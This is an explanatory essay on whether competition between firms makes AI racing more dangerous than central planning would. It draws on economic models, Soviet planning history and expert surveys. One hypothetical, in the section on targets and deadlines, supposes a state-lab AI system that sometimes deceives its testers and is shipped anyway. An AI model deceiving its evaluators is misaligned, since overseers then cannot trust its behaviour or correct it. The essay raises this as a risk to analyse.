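# Does competition between firms in one country make AI racing more dangerous than central planning would?

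## What is being compared

A frontier developer is an organisation that builds the most capable AI systems of its time. Several aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, and some of their leaders warn that the attempt could end in catastrophe. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the American developer Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of rival firms soon voiced support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe one obstacle to slowing down: each firm may reason that if it does so, a rival will press ahead.

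Some writers think the market economy produces that obstacle. Garrison Lovely, in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), attributes much of the danger to firms' pursuit of profit. Others go further and expect a planned economy to avoid the race altogether. Critics answer that planned economies also had races, both with foreign states and among their own ministries, weapons designers and provinces. Several arguments on both sides fail because a key word changes meaning partway through, so this section starts by defining the terms.

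### The terms

Racing risk is the added chance of catastrophe from developers hurrying or cutting safety work to get ahead of a rival. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. With three labs racing, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule sets the share of computing power each lab spends on making its systems more capable, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent. Racing risk in this example is the difference between the two chances, about 69 percentage points. The remaining 6 percent is the risk the technology carries without racing.

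None of these figures is an estimate of the real danger. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When he starts from 25 percent instead, the gap shrinks to 21 percentage points.

A race also needs a prize for coming first, and AI may not have one. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that nobody "won" electricity, cars or computers in a way that changed the balance of power, because the pioneers got rich and everyone else caught up. On that view, AI is a race between nations only if there is some threshold after which the others can never catch the leader. This is a good argument against talk of world domination, but it applies less to firms, since the fear of losing customers is enough to make them hurry. The prize in Gan's model is commercial in this sense.

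The speed-safety trade-off is the assumption that spending resources or time on safety slows a developer down. For example, a lab can use the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models or study how its models go wrong, but chips used for one job are not available for the others. In the simple model in *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer who follows safety procedures spends resources on them and moves at speed 1, while one who ignores them spends none and moves faster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes safety as "a tax on capability".

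Rivalry between firms creates racing risk when they face a trade-off between safety and winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which a firm that cuts safety improves its chance of winning, which encourages its competitors to cut theirs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how every company ends up investing less in safety than it would prefer, while their relative positions stay about the same. This mechanism depends on safety being slow or expensive, so it weakens where safety work also improves the product, for instance by making it more reliable.

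An externality is a harm that falls on people other than those who decide to risk it. AI development creates two. The first is between labs. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any of the three labs would destroy the stakes of all three, but a lab that speeds up weighs only the loss of its own. Gan calls this the hazard externality. The second falls on everyone who owns no stake in any lab. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster matters to firms only because it ends their profits, and they add that firms would find restraint easier if they weighed some of society's losses too. Merging all the labs into one company would remove the first externality but leave the public's exposure unchanged. Part of the appeal of central planning is the hope that a state would take both into account, but whether officials actually do so depends on the officials and can't be settled by definition.

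Under central planning, a state authority, rather than the market, sets output and allocates resources. In the Soviet Union, the state planning committee, Gosplan, drew up five-year plans for the whole economy. For much of the Soviet period, a supply committee, Gossnab, allocated materials that enterprises in a market economy would have bought. Managers' rewards and careers depended on meeting plan targets, which were outputs or deadlines set by their superiors. A state that planned AI this way would decide how many AI chips the country makes, which institute gets them, and what the institute must deliver by what date.

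### Three levels of rivalry

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. A comparison of economic systems must also include internal rivalry, which falls between these two levels. Internal rivalry is competition between state bodies, managers or regions inside one planned or state-directed system. For example, two design bureaus might want the same ministry's contract, or two provincial governments might each want the national AI laboratory. Foreign rivalry, which is competition between states, can put pressure on both market and planned economies.

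Central planning removes competition between private firms more or less by definition, but it does not necessarily remove competition at the other two levels. People who say that planning "ends competition" are usually thinking only of firms.

Game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, does little to distinguish competition between firms from competition between countries. Fudenberg and Koh describe their two players as profit-maximising firms, but remark in a footnote that their results might also apply to the United States and China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models its players as countries. A theorem about two players who both want to be first is therefore no evidence against markets in particular. It would also hold for two state design bureaus if their chiefs gained as much from coming first as a company's owners do and lost as little from a disaster, and much of the disagreement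 is about whether they would.

The levels also affect one another. Amodei said American firms could slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and finding no one with a clear answer. If American firms can't agree to slow down until that question is answered, foreign rivalry helps keep the domestic race going.

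### A fair comparison

To learn how the domestic economic system affects racing risk, one has to vary that system while holding foreign rivalry constant. There are four cases.

| | No foreign rival | A foreign rival |
|---|---|---|
| Market economy | Firms race each other | Firms race each other and the rival state's developers |
| Planned economy | Internal rivalry only | Internal rivalry, plus a race with the rival state |

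A fair comparison between competing firms and central planning assumes the same foreign rivalry in both cases. Unfair comparisons change the rivalry along with the economic system, and they are common on both sides of the debate. A defender of planning may compare today's American firms, with China behind them, to a planned economy in a world with no other state to race. That comparison credits planning with the benefits of having no foreign rival. A defender of markets may blame planning for the Soviet side of the nuclear arms race, even though the Soviet Union was racing against a market economy.

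For AI in 2026, the fair question is roughly whether the United States, facing the same China, would take more or fewer risks if a planning authority replaced Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Keeping China the same is somewhat artificial, since a country that abolished its markets would probably change its foreign relations too. But otherwise the effect of the economic system cannot be separated from the effect of having a foreign rival. Gan's figures belong in the left-hand column because his model contains no such rival.

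### Two measures of risk

"More dangerous" can mean that dangerous AI arrives sooner or that a catastrophe is more likely once it arrives. The debate often conflates these, even though one risk can rise while the other falls.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) separates the effect of having more firms from the effect of giving each firm more resources. In the model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms brings AGI sooner and raises the chance of doom once it arrives. Giving each firm more resources also always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the chance of doom once AGI arrives depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical level. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, explains that when there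 are few competitors, a firm with more resources may put more into safety as well as capability, so that AGI comes earlier and is safer.

Delay does not by itself make AI safer. Fudenberg and Koh assume that AI systems already too advanced for existing safety knowledge keep producing risk while development is paused. Gan's result depends on safety knowledge growing during the delay. Without that growth, slowing down only lengthens the exposure to risk, and racing labs would not choose it, nor would a common rule require it.

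The comparison depends on whether it covers a fixed period or assumes that both economies eventually reach AGI. Suppose a market economy has an 80 percent chance of reaching AGI within twenty years and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if it does. A planned economy has a 30 percent chance of reaching AGI in that time and a 50 percent chance of catastrophe if it does. Over the twenty years, the total risk of catastrophe is nearly equal, at 16 percent for the market economy and 15 percent for the planned one. If both eventually reach AGI, the planned economy is two and a half times as dangerous. So if planned economies do innovate slowly, that would delay AGI, but it isn't evidence that they would develop it carefully.

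### Planners on paper and in offices

Economists often compare a race with what a social planner would choose. The planner is an imagined decision-maker who counts everyone's gains and losses. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race to AGI, assumes a benevolent planner who faces no competitive pressure. This planner deploys AGI only when the expected gain, summed over all the players, exceeds the expected loss from ruin.

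The planner in the model waits longer than the racing firms because the modeller gave it no rival and made everyone's interests its own. A real planning authority, such as Gosplan, is staffed by people with careers, who see only part of the economy, depend on what their subordinates report, and answer to political leaders who may badly want to beat another country. The model therefore doesn't show that central planning would be safer. Economists use the same device to judge taxes and safety rules for market economies, and using it is not an argument for abolishing those economies. Gan's common rule is narrower still, because it maximises the joint payoff of the labs and leaves out consumers and any losses outside the industry. He therefore does not present it as a social optimum.

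Economy-wide planning also differs from a single government-run development project, which can exist within a market economy, as the Apollo programme did. Even if the United States nationalised every frontier AI developer, its farms, shops and carmakers would remain in the market. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that "cautious public entry" can improve welfare in some environments. In this approach, a government sponsors an AI project that puts safety ahead of speed and works beside private firms, encouraging them to be more careful. Evidence in favour of a state AI laboratory is therefore not evidence for planning the economy, and the poor quality of Soviet consumer goods is weak evidence of how one well-funded state laboratory would behave.

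### Who builds frontier AI in December 2026

Companies produced over 90 percent of notable frontier models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report*, an annual survey of the field. The leading American developers released new flagship models within days of each other in November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* dates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November, and three Google models to between 10 and 18 November. Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a widely used index of model capability, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article also puts OpenAI, Google and Meta ahead of the Chinese firms.

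China's developers are companies too, though they work under state direction. Alibaba has made AGI its primary goal, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, and competes at home with Tencent, Moonshot and DeepSeek. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of strong Chinese developers, compared with three American champions. Many of them receive public money. Quartz cites an estimate that government guidance funds, which invest on the state's behalf, have put $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000.

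The American case is not a pure market either. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the US government asked it to. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two of its models.

Competition and central planning can't be compared directly here, because no centrally planned economy has built a frontier AI system. Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, closed in 1991, decades before the first such system. There are three kinds of indirect evidence. Formal models can isolate a single cause, but their results follow from the assumptions built into them about prizes and hazards. Soviet and Maoist history shows how real planners acted under pressure, but they were managing reactors, rockets and grain rather than AI. China and the United States are building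 frontier AI today, but both economies mix competition and planning, in different proportions, and the two countries are also rivals.

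## The case that competition between firms drives the race

In his Jacobin essay, Garrison Lovely predicts that profit-maximising companies will keep developing AI and impose risks on everyone else without their consent. He argues that profit gives companies a reason to build AGI, that rivalry makes them hurry, and that most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Any one of these claims could be true without the others, and a planned economy would not address all three equally well.

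### Why companies want AGI

AGI would let companies replace employees, whose wages are one of the largest costs of almost any business. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *What do socialism and effective altruism have in common?* (2024), Lovely reasons that because profit is revenue minus cost, a system that did the same work faster and for less money would raise profits across the economy. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of Lovely's later book, reports his observation that AI companies have been remarkably candid about wanting to do away with human labour.

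Lovely thinks governments have a weaker motive than companies to build AGI. Governments want economic growth and military strength, but also stability, popular support and respect abroad, and AGI would help with some of these and damage others. For example, Americans are generally expected to look for work before they receive welfare, and that system could not cope with 90 percent unemployment. The government, not the company that sold the AI, would have to deal with the unemployed.

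This argument is weaker for a government that fears another government. Lovely's list includes military advantage, and a state that thinks its survival is at stake may let that outweigh everything else. The philosopher David Chalmers told Lovely that a socialist world would still have strong incentives to build AGI. Lovely accepted that this might be true, but also pointed out that private labs, rather than governments, were building the most capable general models. They still are, but this is weak evidence about motives, since market economies leave most industries to companies.

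A related argument is that a planned economy would accumulate computing hardware more slowly than a market economy, and so reach AGI later. Developers need huge numbers of chips to train and run AI systems. In a market economy, a company can own the chips and keep the income from them, so it has a reason to buy more if it expects large returns. A planning authority could decide to spend a fifth of national income on chips, but the officials who made that decision might gain no more from it than anyone else.

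People who like markets can accept the hardware argument and count it in the market's favour, since it explains why markets develop useful technology quickly. It is a reason for concern only if AI is arriving too fast. The argument is also only about when AGI arrives, not how carefully it is built. And it assumes that officials have little to gain from accumulating chips, but a minister whose promotion depended on how many chips the country installed would have a strong personal motive too.

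Organisations that did not start out seeking profit can also come to pursue it. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all began as independent organisations with a public mission. By the time of Lovely's essay, Google owned DeepMind, Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and Anthropic had taken up to $6 billion from Google and Amazon. A developer at one leading lab told Lovely that the labs' leaders sought profit mainly to raise funds, because they expected AI to end the need for money. But the investors then pressed for profit.

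OpenAI had tried to guard against this by giving control to a nonprofit board with a legal duty to humanity rather than to investors. In November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, which disrupted a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Microsoft offered a job to every OpenAI employee, most of the staff threatened to accept, and Altman was back within a week. Later reporting suggested that the board had lost trust in Altman and was not acting on an immediate safety concern, so the episode doesn't clearly show profit overriding caution. Still, the board could not enforce its decision once investors and staff both stood to lose money.

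The profit motive affects what companies build as well as how fast. Lovely's rough model is that AI systems earn more if they are more capable and can carry out long tasks on their own, while safety work takes effort away from both. Many people who worry about AI think a system would need to be clever and autonomous to threaten humanity. Lovely notes some exceptions to the model, since very capable models may cost too much to run, customers may not want software that sets its own priorities, and some safety work makes a product easier to sell. Even where the model holds, the danger it describes doesn't come from racing, because a monopoly would also want to sell autonomous systems.

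### Why they hurry

A company without rivals could take its time and still collect the profit, so competition is needed to explain the hurry. This part of the argument is much older than AI. Karl Marx argued in *Capital* that competition compels each capitalist to act as he does, whatever he wishes. For example, a factory owner who shortened the working day out of kindness would have higher costs than his rivals and might go bankrupt. On this view, replacing greedy owners with kind ones would change very little. Dean (2026), in *AI is Capital*, writes in the same tradition when she calls capital an "acephalous", or headless, process of accumulation.

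This view of AI doesn't depend on Marxism. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, has said he doesn't think intentions particularly matter under such intense competitive pressure. Lovely's main example is Google's response to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. Google declared a "code red", reconsidered how much risk it would accept, and rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, although employees had called it "a pathological liar". OpenAI was the more idealistic of the two, yet its product made Google less cautious. In Lovely's account, each lab's leader reasons that somebody will build AGI and that his own team is more trustworthy than the others. These leaders may all be sincere and still speed up the race together.

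Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, explain this pressure in economic terms in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They call development responsible if most people would consider the remaining risk tolerable and accept the evidence used to estimate it. Responsible development costs money because a company has to test its systems, study their effects on society and sometimes give up a lucrative product. A profit-seeking company will therefore spend on it only until the next dollar would earn more elsewhere.

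Suppose a lab can spend another million dollars on either safety testing or faster development. Testing would save it $1.5 million in lawsuits and lost customers, while faster development would bring in $1.2 million, so the lab chooses testing. (These figures are invented.) Then a rival appears, and the same million could determine which of them launches first, so spending it on speed is now worth $3 million. The lab therefore chooses speed, even though testing would still save it $1.5 million.

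The rival then faces the same choice more urgently, because it has just fallen behind. Askell and colleagues argue that the labs could keep cutting until the winner gains almost nothing.

The argument depends on there being an advantage to being first. Askell and colleagues admit that there may not be one, and present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases. Latecomers can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and learn what regulators will allow, and some studies find that these benefits often outweigh those of being early. A company far ahead of its rivals also has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

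Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and market pressure make established industries pay for more of the harm they cause. If they are right, competition is dangerous mainly where the law is weak, and a market economy can strengthen the law without abolishing competition.

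### Who pays for a catastrophe

One objection to the case against markets is that unsafe products already hurt the companies that sell them. Customers avoid the products, injured people sue, and regulators may impose burdensome rules on the whole industry. Askell and colleagues accept this, and would expect companies to spend the right amount on product safety if markets worked well and both companies and customers knew exactly how much harm to expect. Lovely also concedes that a chatbot that tells people how to make weapons is bad for the company that sells it.

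The objection works best for harms that are frequent, visible and limited to customers. If an AI system keeps making mistakes in a firm's accounts, the firm will notice and switch to another supplier. Catastrophic risks are harder for customers to judge in advance, just as airline passengers cannot inspect the software that flies the plane. Customers could wait to see which systems fail, but waiting does not help if the first serious failure is irreversible.

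The victims may also not be customers. Askell and colleagues give the example of a car with faulty brakes, which can injure pedestrians as well as the driver. A pedestrian can sue, but a company that caused a large enough disaster could not pay for all the damage, because it can lose no more than it owns. If a company worth $500 billion caused $50 trillion of damage, the courts could make it pay for at most 1 percent. Future generations could neither sue the company nor stop buying its products. The courts therefore give companies a good reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but a much weaker one to prevent the disasters that people fear from AGI.

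Lovely describes protection against such disasters as a global public good, which markets underprovide because everyone benefits but only the provider pays. He has argued that governments are more likely than firms to pay for it. That is plausible up to a point, since a government answers for a whole country and a company mainly for its shareholders. But the United States has only about 4 percent of the world's people, so even a government that cared equally about every American would fail to consider most of the possible victims.

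### Would companies risk their own ruin?

Yann LeCun, who was then running AI at Meta, said in a public debate, "If it's dangerous, we won't build it." The objection is reasonable, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the shareholders, the executives and their families, and no amount of market share would be worth that.

Lovely's answer, which he presents as a playful idea, is that a company run purely for shareholder value would treat bankruptcy and extinction similarly. Its worth cannot fall below zero in either case, while its possible profits have no upper limit, so a gamble that is attractive when the downside is bankruptcy remains attractive when the downside is extinction. The idea is clever but doesn't explain much by itself, because people run companies, and Lovely acknowledges that Google's chief executive, board and shareholders would all see the difference.

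Firms can race toward ruin without anyone choosing it, because executives may believe the danger is small. Lovely points to a selection effect in which founders of AI labs tend to be unusually optimistic about AI, even when they accept that it could be catastrophic. Distrust of rivals adds to this. If a company expects a competitor to release something worse, pressing ahead can seem safer. Askell and colleagues note that a company could even release a system it considers worse than no system at all if it thought a rival would otherwise release one that was worse still. In formal models, too, firms can race even when it leaves them worse off, if each ignores the danger its haste creates for the others.

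Fear of catastrophe has not stopped people from working on AI. Lovely cites a 2022 survey in which nearly half of machine-learning researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. Months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman said, perhaps jokingly, that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

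These answers support the claim that companies might race towards disaster, but they also make it less specific to companies. The head of a government laboratory could be just as optimistic and just as sure that a rival abroad would be more reckless.

### How experts rate the danger

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 risks from AI. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. "Competitive dynamics", meaning an AI race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, scored 3.49 out of 5. It tied for the highest average severity with dangerous AI capabilities and with AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks.

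They put the chance that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 at 16.6 percent, assuming governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks. Catastrophic harm means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. This threshold is far below extinction, and some financial crises would meet it. Saeri and colleagues caution that such figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

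The experts rated only the risks in their own areas of expertise, but Saeri and colleagues also asked all of them to choose the three risks that worried them most. Competitive dynamics did not make the top five. Competition may matter more than this ranking suggests, because it can make other dangers worse. Several experts mentioned race pressures when explaining their ratings of the most severe risks.

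The study supports the claim that racing is dangerous, but it doesn't show that markets cause the danger. Its definition of competitive dynamics covers both AI developers and "state-like actors", so an expert who feared only a race between the US and Chinese governments could have given competitive dynamics the same high score as an expert who feared a race between OpenAI and Google.

The experts also estimated the risks if governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics then fell to about 7 percent, one of the largest drops for any risk. The study described those efforts only vaguely, so different experts may have imagined different policies. But replacing the market economy would hardly count as practical and cost-effective, so the experts apparently think much milder changes could remove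 over half of the danger.

### What planning would remove

Central planning would remove private profit as a reason to build AGI, so officials might be slower to start. Other reasons would remain, including economic growth, military power and prestige. How much the motive to build AGI weakened would depend on how much the government wanted those things.

The clearest advantage of central planning is that it would remove the rivalry between firms. If one authority controlled every AI laboratory in the country, no laboratory would need to release a system early to keep its customers, and Google would have had no reason to rush out Bard. But a merger of all the firms would also end competition between them, and a safety rule that bound every firm would end the harmful part of it. Askell and colleagues recommend this limited kind of cooperation, in which companies maintain an acceptable standard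 of safety and still compete over everything else. They think it is more likely to succeed if the companies trust each other and if a company that keeps its word loses little when another breaks it.

Central planning would make decision-makers bear the harm they cause to others only if officials suffer when the public does. In a market economy, the company that builds a dangerous system is separate from the regulators and courts that can punish it, whereas a planning state may own the laboratory, write its safety rules and appoint the judges. Leaders who care about safety can impose it quickly, but if they don't care, it is hard to see who would stop them. The experts in the Delphi study rated the concentration of power among the most severe AI risks, with an 18 percent chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. Putting all of a country's AI under one authority could increase that risk.

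Lovely does not argue for central planning. He told Clearer Thinking that markets are an effective means of exchange, that socialists disagree about how much the state should own, and that changing everything at once often goes badly. He describes one form of socialism in which worker-owned firms compete in a market. That would change who received the profits from AI, but the firms could still lose customers to each other, so they would have a reason to hurry. In *Obsolete*, Lovely proposes a plan for deciding the future of AI democratically.

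For AI research, he suggests an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. The United States, China and European countries would contribute and share the benefits. It would weaken the profit motive and could also ease rivalry between countries, which planning within one country cannot do. But he concedes that gathering the best researchers in one place and giving them tens of billions of dollars might bring AGI sooner.

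## The case that planned economies would race too

Lovely's critics agree with him that the hurry to build advanced AI makes it harder to build safely, and that competition between firms causes some of the hurry. But they doubt that other economic systems would do much better. The Soviet Union had almost no private firms, and it still built nuclear and biological weapons. The Chinese government promotes AI because it wants security, growth and an advantage over other countries, and it would presumably still want them if it abolished the country's markets.

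One critic who raises this objection grants that capitalism probably speeds AI up, but thinks the difference between systems is too small to make the economy a useful place to intervene. Others blame AI companies and their investors for much of the danger, but hesitate to blame capitalism because they suspect that Soviet or Chinese institutions would do no better. Chalmers similarly remarks that a socialist world would still want AGI. Lovely has replied to his critics that he was describing AI development as it is now, and that he had made few claims about a completely different system.

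A government could want AGI badly without racing for it, though. If it had one laboratory and no foreign rival, it could take thirty years to build it. A foreign rival would make the government hurry, but would have the same effect on a market economy. To show that planning is no safer, the critics need to explain why officials in one country would compete with each other, or why they would neglect danger for some other reason. Economists who studied the Soviet Union and its allies described several such reasons.

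Planners may also have a motive for building AGI that companies lack. A planning authority has to work out how much steel, grain and electricity a whole country will need, and an advanced AI might do this far better than officials can. But a government may prefer AI that helps it keep order. Lovely told Clearer Thinking that he had seen arguments that China, for the sake of stability, cared more about tools such as facial recognition than about AGI. Some Chinese developers now pursue AGI openly, but they are companies, so their conduct is poor evidence of what planners would want.

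### Competition between officials

In "How to Organise Competition?", written in December 1917, Lenin claimed that socialism would for the first time let the mass of people take part in competition. "Socialist competition" later became the name for contests in which workers and factories tried to outproduce each other for honours and bonuses.

Officials also compete without an organised contest. Ministries want bigger budgets, directors want promotion, and all depend on the favour of the same few leaders. The economist Alec Nove called the Soviet system "centralised pluralism", because ministries lobbied for resources and pursued their own interests under a nominally single plan.

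Suppose a planning authority has 100,000 AI chips, and two institutes each ask for 70,000. The officials can't tell which institute is better, so they favour whichever first shows them an impressive system. Each director is in much the same position as the head of a firm. If he spends a month on safety tests, the other institute may present its system first, and he could lose his chips, his best staff and his standing with the leaders.

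The authority could end this race by giving all the chips to one institute. But then it would have to rely on what that institute told it. If the director said the next system would take ten years and half the country's chips, nobody else would know enough to contradict him. A second institute provides a check on the first, so planners have a reason to keep both.

The country's leaders could still order both institutes to stop, which no chief executive can do to a competitor. Rivalry between the institutes is therefore most dangerous when the leaders themselves want speed, or when they can't see that the institutes are cutting corners.

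It is hard to say whether directors in a planned economy would compete as fiercely as founders. The founder of a successful AI company can gain billions of dollars, while a director might gain a promotion and a better flat. But directors may have more to lose. A founder who loses usually stays rich, while a director may never run anything again, and in a harsh dictatorship he might also go to prison. The threat of prison could make him more careful about accidents or lead him to hide them.

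### Budgets that stretch

The Hungarian economist János Kornai gave the best-known account of how money works in a planned economy. In *Economics of Shortage* (1980), he described enterprises with a "soft budget constraint", meaning that the state usually covers their losses, for example with a subsidy, a tax reduction or a loan that nobody expects them to repay. An enterprise with a hard budget constraint has to close if it can't cover its costs from what it earns.

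Soft budgets remove one cause of racing, the risk of bankruptcy. Marx's kind factory owner faces that risk if he falls behind his rivals. The director of a state laboratory could spend an extra year on safety without bankrupting it.

However, soft budgets also remove a limit on expansion. Kornai thought managers almost always want to expand, partly because running something bigger brings more prestige. He also thought a manager who expects the state to cover his losses has little reason to hold back. Such a manager would ask for as many chips as he could get. In a market economy, investors who lose faith in AI can stop paying for data centres, but a state laboratory could keep growing as long as its backers stayed in power.

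Kornai recognised that budgets can be soft in market economies too. Governments rescue large companies when they think a collapse would do too much damage, and they might well rescue an AI company that the armed forces relied on. So planned and market economies differ in degree here, and the difference could shrink as AI companies become more important to the state.

### Targets and deadlines

A plan target can make managers hurry even when they have no rival. *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), by the economist Joseph Berliner, draws on interviews with émigrés who had worked in Soviet industry. Managers earned large bonuses for meeting the plan and lost them if they fell even slightly short. The last 1 percent of output could therefore matter more to a manager than the 10 percent before it.

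Imagine the director of a state AI laboratory must deliver a system that reaches a certain test score by 1 December. In mid-November it does, but an engineer reports that the system sometimes deceives its testers and that she needs three months to find out why. The director will get a bonus worth half his salary if he delivers on time, and a reprimand if he waits until February. The deception may do no harm for years, and by then he will probably have another job.

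The director in this example is not racing, since he isn't trying to get ahead of anyone. He would be part of a race if his superiors had chosen the date to beat another country, or if he had won the project by promising an earlier date than a colleague did. The danger to the public is much the same in every case, so a comparison that counted only racing risk would make planning look safer than it is. It would leave out the haste that comes from deadlines alone.

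Targets can also slow managers down. When a factory exceeds its target, planners tend to raise the next year's target, a practice economists call the ratchet. The managers in Berliner's study tried to get easy targets, hide some of their capacity and avoid beating the plan by too much. A company competing for customers has no similar reason to stop once it has done enough. Plan targets might therefore make work fairly slow overall, with a rush before each deadline. That pattern would delay AGI, but developers might still finish the system in a hurry.

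Planners could try to solve this by making safety part of the target. In his work on "success indicators", the measures superiors use to judge managers, Nove explained why this is difficult. When planners set sheet steel targets in tonnes, factories made the sheets too thick, because thick sheets weigh more. Managers given a target of 500 safety tests a year would probably choose easy ones. Regulators in market economies have the same problem, and AI companies can also choose tests that their systems will pass. But a manager under central planning depends on his superiors' measures for almost everything, while a company must also satisfy customers, who notice when the steel is too thick.

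### Who checks the work

When Clearer Thinking asked Lovely whether governments can manage new technology, he cited nuclear power and air travel as risky industries that US regulation has made much safer. In both, most operators are companies, and a separate agency inspects them. If the agency grounds an airline's planes, it doesn't share the airline's financial loss.

Under central planning, the state would own the airline as well. If one minister were responsible for both flights and inspections, grounding planes would make him miss his own target for flights. Putting the inspectors under a different minister would help, but both ministers would still answer to the same leaders. If those leaders cared mostly about the number of flights, an inspector would need courage to ground a plane.

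The leaders may also never hear of a problem. Suppose an engineer at a state laboratory finds a dangerous fault. Her warning has to pass through her head of department, the director, the ministry and the leader's advisers, each of whom will look bad if the project stops. If each of the four has a 70 percent chance of passing the warning on honestly, it has only a 24 percent chance of reaching the top. (These figures are invented.)

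Large companies have hierarchies too, and their managers also dislike bad news. But in a country with a free press and independent courts, an engineer whose superiors ignore her can go to a journalist, a regulator or a lawyer. Lovely gave the example of a Microsoft whistleblower who had just gone public about images that the company's Copilot AI was producing. An engineer has much less chance of being heard where the state owns the newspapers and judges obey its leaders, and still less if the whole project is secret.

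This advantage of open societies is real but limited, because AI companies keep many secrets. Lovely said that people who worry about extinction and people who worry about AI's present harms both want better legal protection for whistleblowers in the labs. They evidently think that employees can't yet speak freely.

### Illegal laboratories

Some critics argue that if a planning authority decided not to build AGI, the black market would build it anyway. Planned economies have always had black markets, because official prices leave people unable to buy things they want, and an illegal AGI would be as profitable as a legal one. The illegal version might be more dangerous, since a secret team would face no public criticism and would already be used to evading the law.

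This argument is weak for frontier AI. Smugglers can bring in jeans or radios a few at a time, but a frontier developer's chips fill whole data centres and use a great deal of electricity. Lovely mentions that OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, its 2023 model. Few criminals could raise that much, and a state that allocated all chips and electricity would have a good chance of noticing where they went.

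The argument becomes more plausible if illegal developers don't have to start from nothing. They could steal a finished model, or wait until better methods made training cheap. A ministry with thousands of chips for an approved purpose might quietly divert some to an unapproved one. Berliner found that Soviet managers routinely broke rules to meet their targets, often while their superiors ignored it. An unauthorised project inside a state institute seems more likely than a criminal gang with its own data centre.

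### Is dictatorship to blame?

Defenders of planning can answer that many of these faults come from one-party dictatorship. A democracy could plan its economy and still have a free press, independent courts and safety inspectors who report to parliament.

This answers the argument about hidden warnings well, but it is less convincing about budgets and targets. Ministries in democracies also fight over money, and an elected planning authority would still need a way to judge its managers. Elections could also add deadlines, if a government wanted to announce a success before the vote.

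Kornai doubted that a country could easily have central planning without dictatorship. In *The Socialist System* (1992), he traced the main features of communist economies to the undivided power of the party, which led to state ownership and then to control by officials. But he was describing countries where a communist party had taken power first, so we can't infer from his account whether an established democracy would stay democratic if it adopted planning.

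### A democratic plan

Aaron Benanav of Cornell University describes his proposal for a democratic alternative, one of the most detailed current ones, in The Ideas Letter's *A Real Political Economy of Technology*. Firms would still trade with each other, paying for supplies and running costs in points. People would receive separate credits for their own spending. A firm could not turn its leftover points into anyone's income or save them to pay for expansion. For a large investment, it would have to apply to a board for its industry, made up of technical experts and elected representatives of workers, consumers and the wider society. The boards would choose between competing proposals by weighing their social benefits against their costs.

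Firms in this system would run their daily business without asking permission, so it is not central planning in the usual sense. Benanav also accepts part of the case against the older kind of planning. According to *Socialism After AI*, an essay in The Ideas Letter by his critic Evgeny Morozov, he thinks state socialism organised itself around gross output much as capitalism organises itself around profit.

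Benanav's essay mentions harms from AI such as bias, heavy energy use and worse jobs, but does not discuss the possibility that AI could cause a catastrophe. Still, his proposal would weaken the incentive to race, because a firm that built the best AI system could not use the profits to build the next one. Training a frontier system would also need a large investment, so a board would have the chance to refuse before the work began. In Benanav's example, an AI project for a school district might take 20 to 30 million of the 100 million points that the whole education sector has to invest in a year, so the board would have to give up other investments to fund it.

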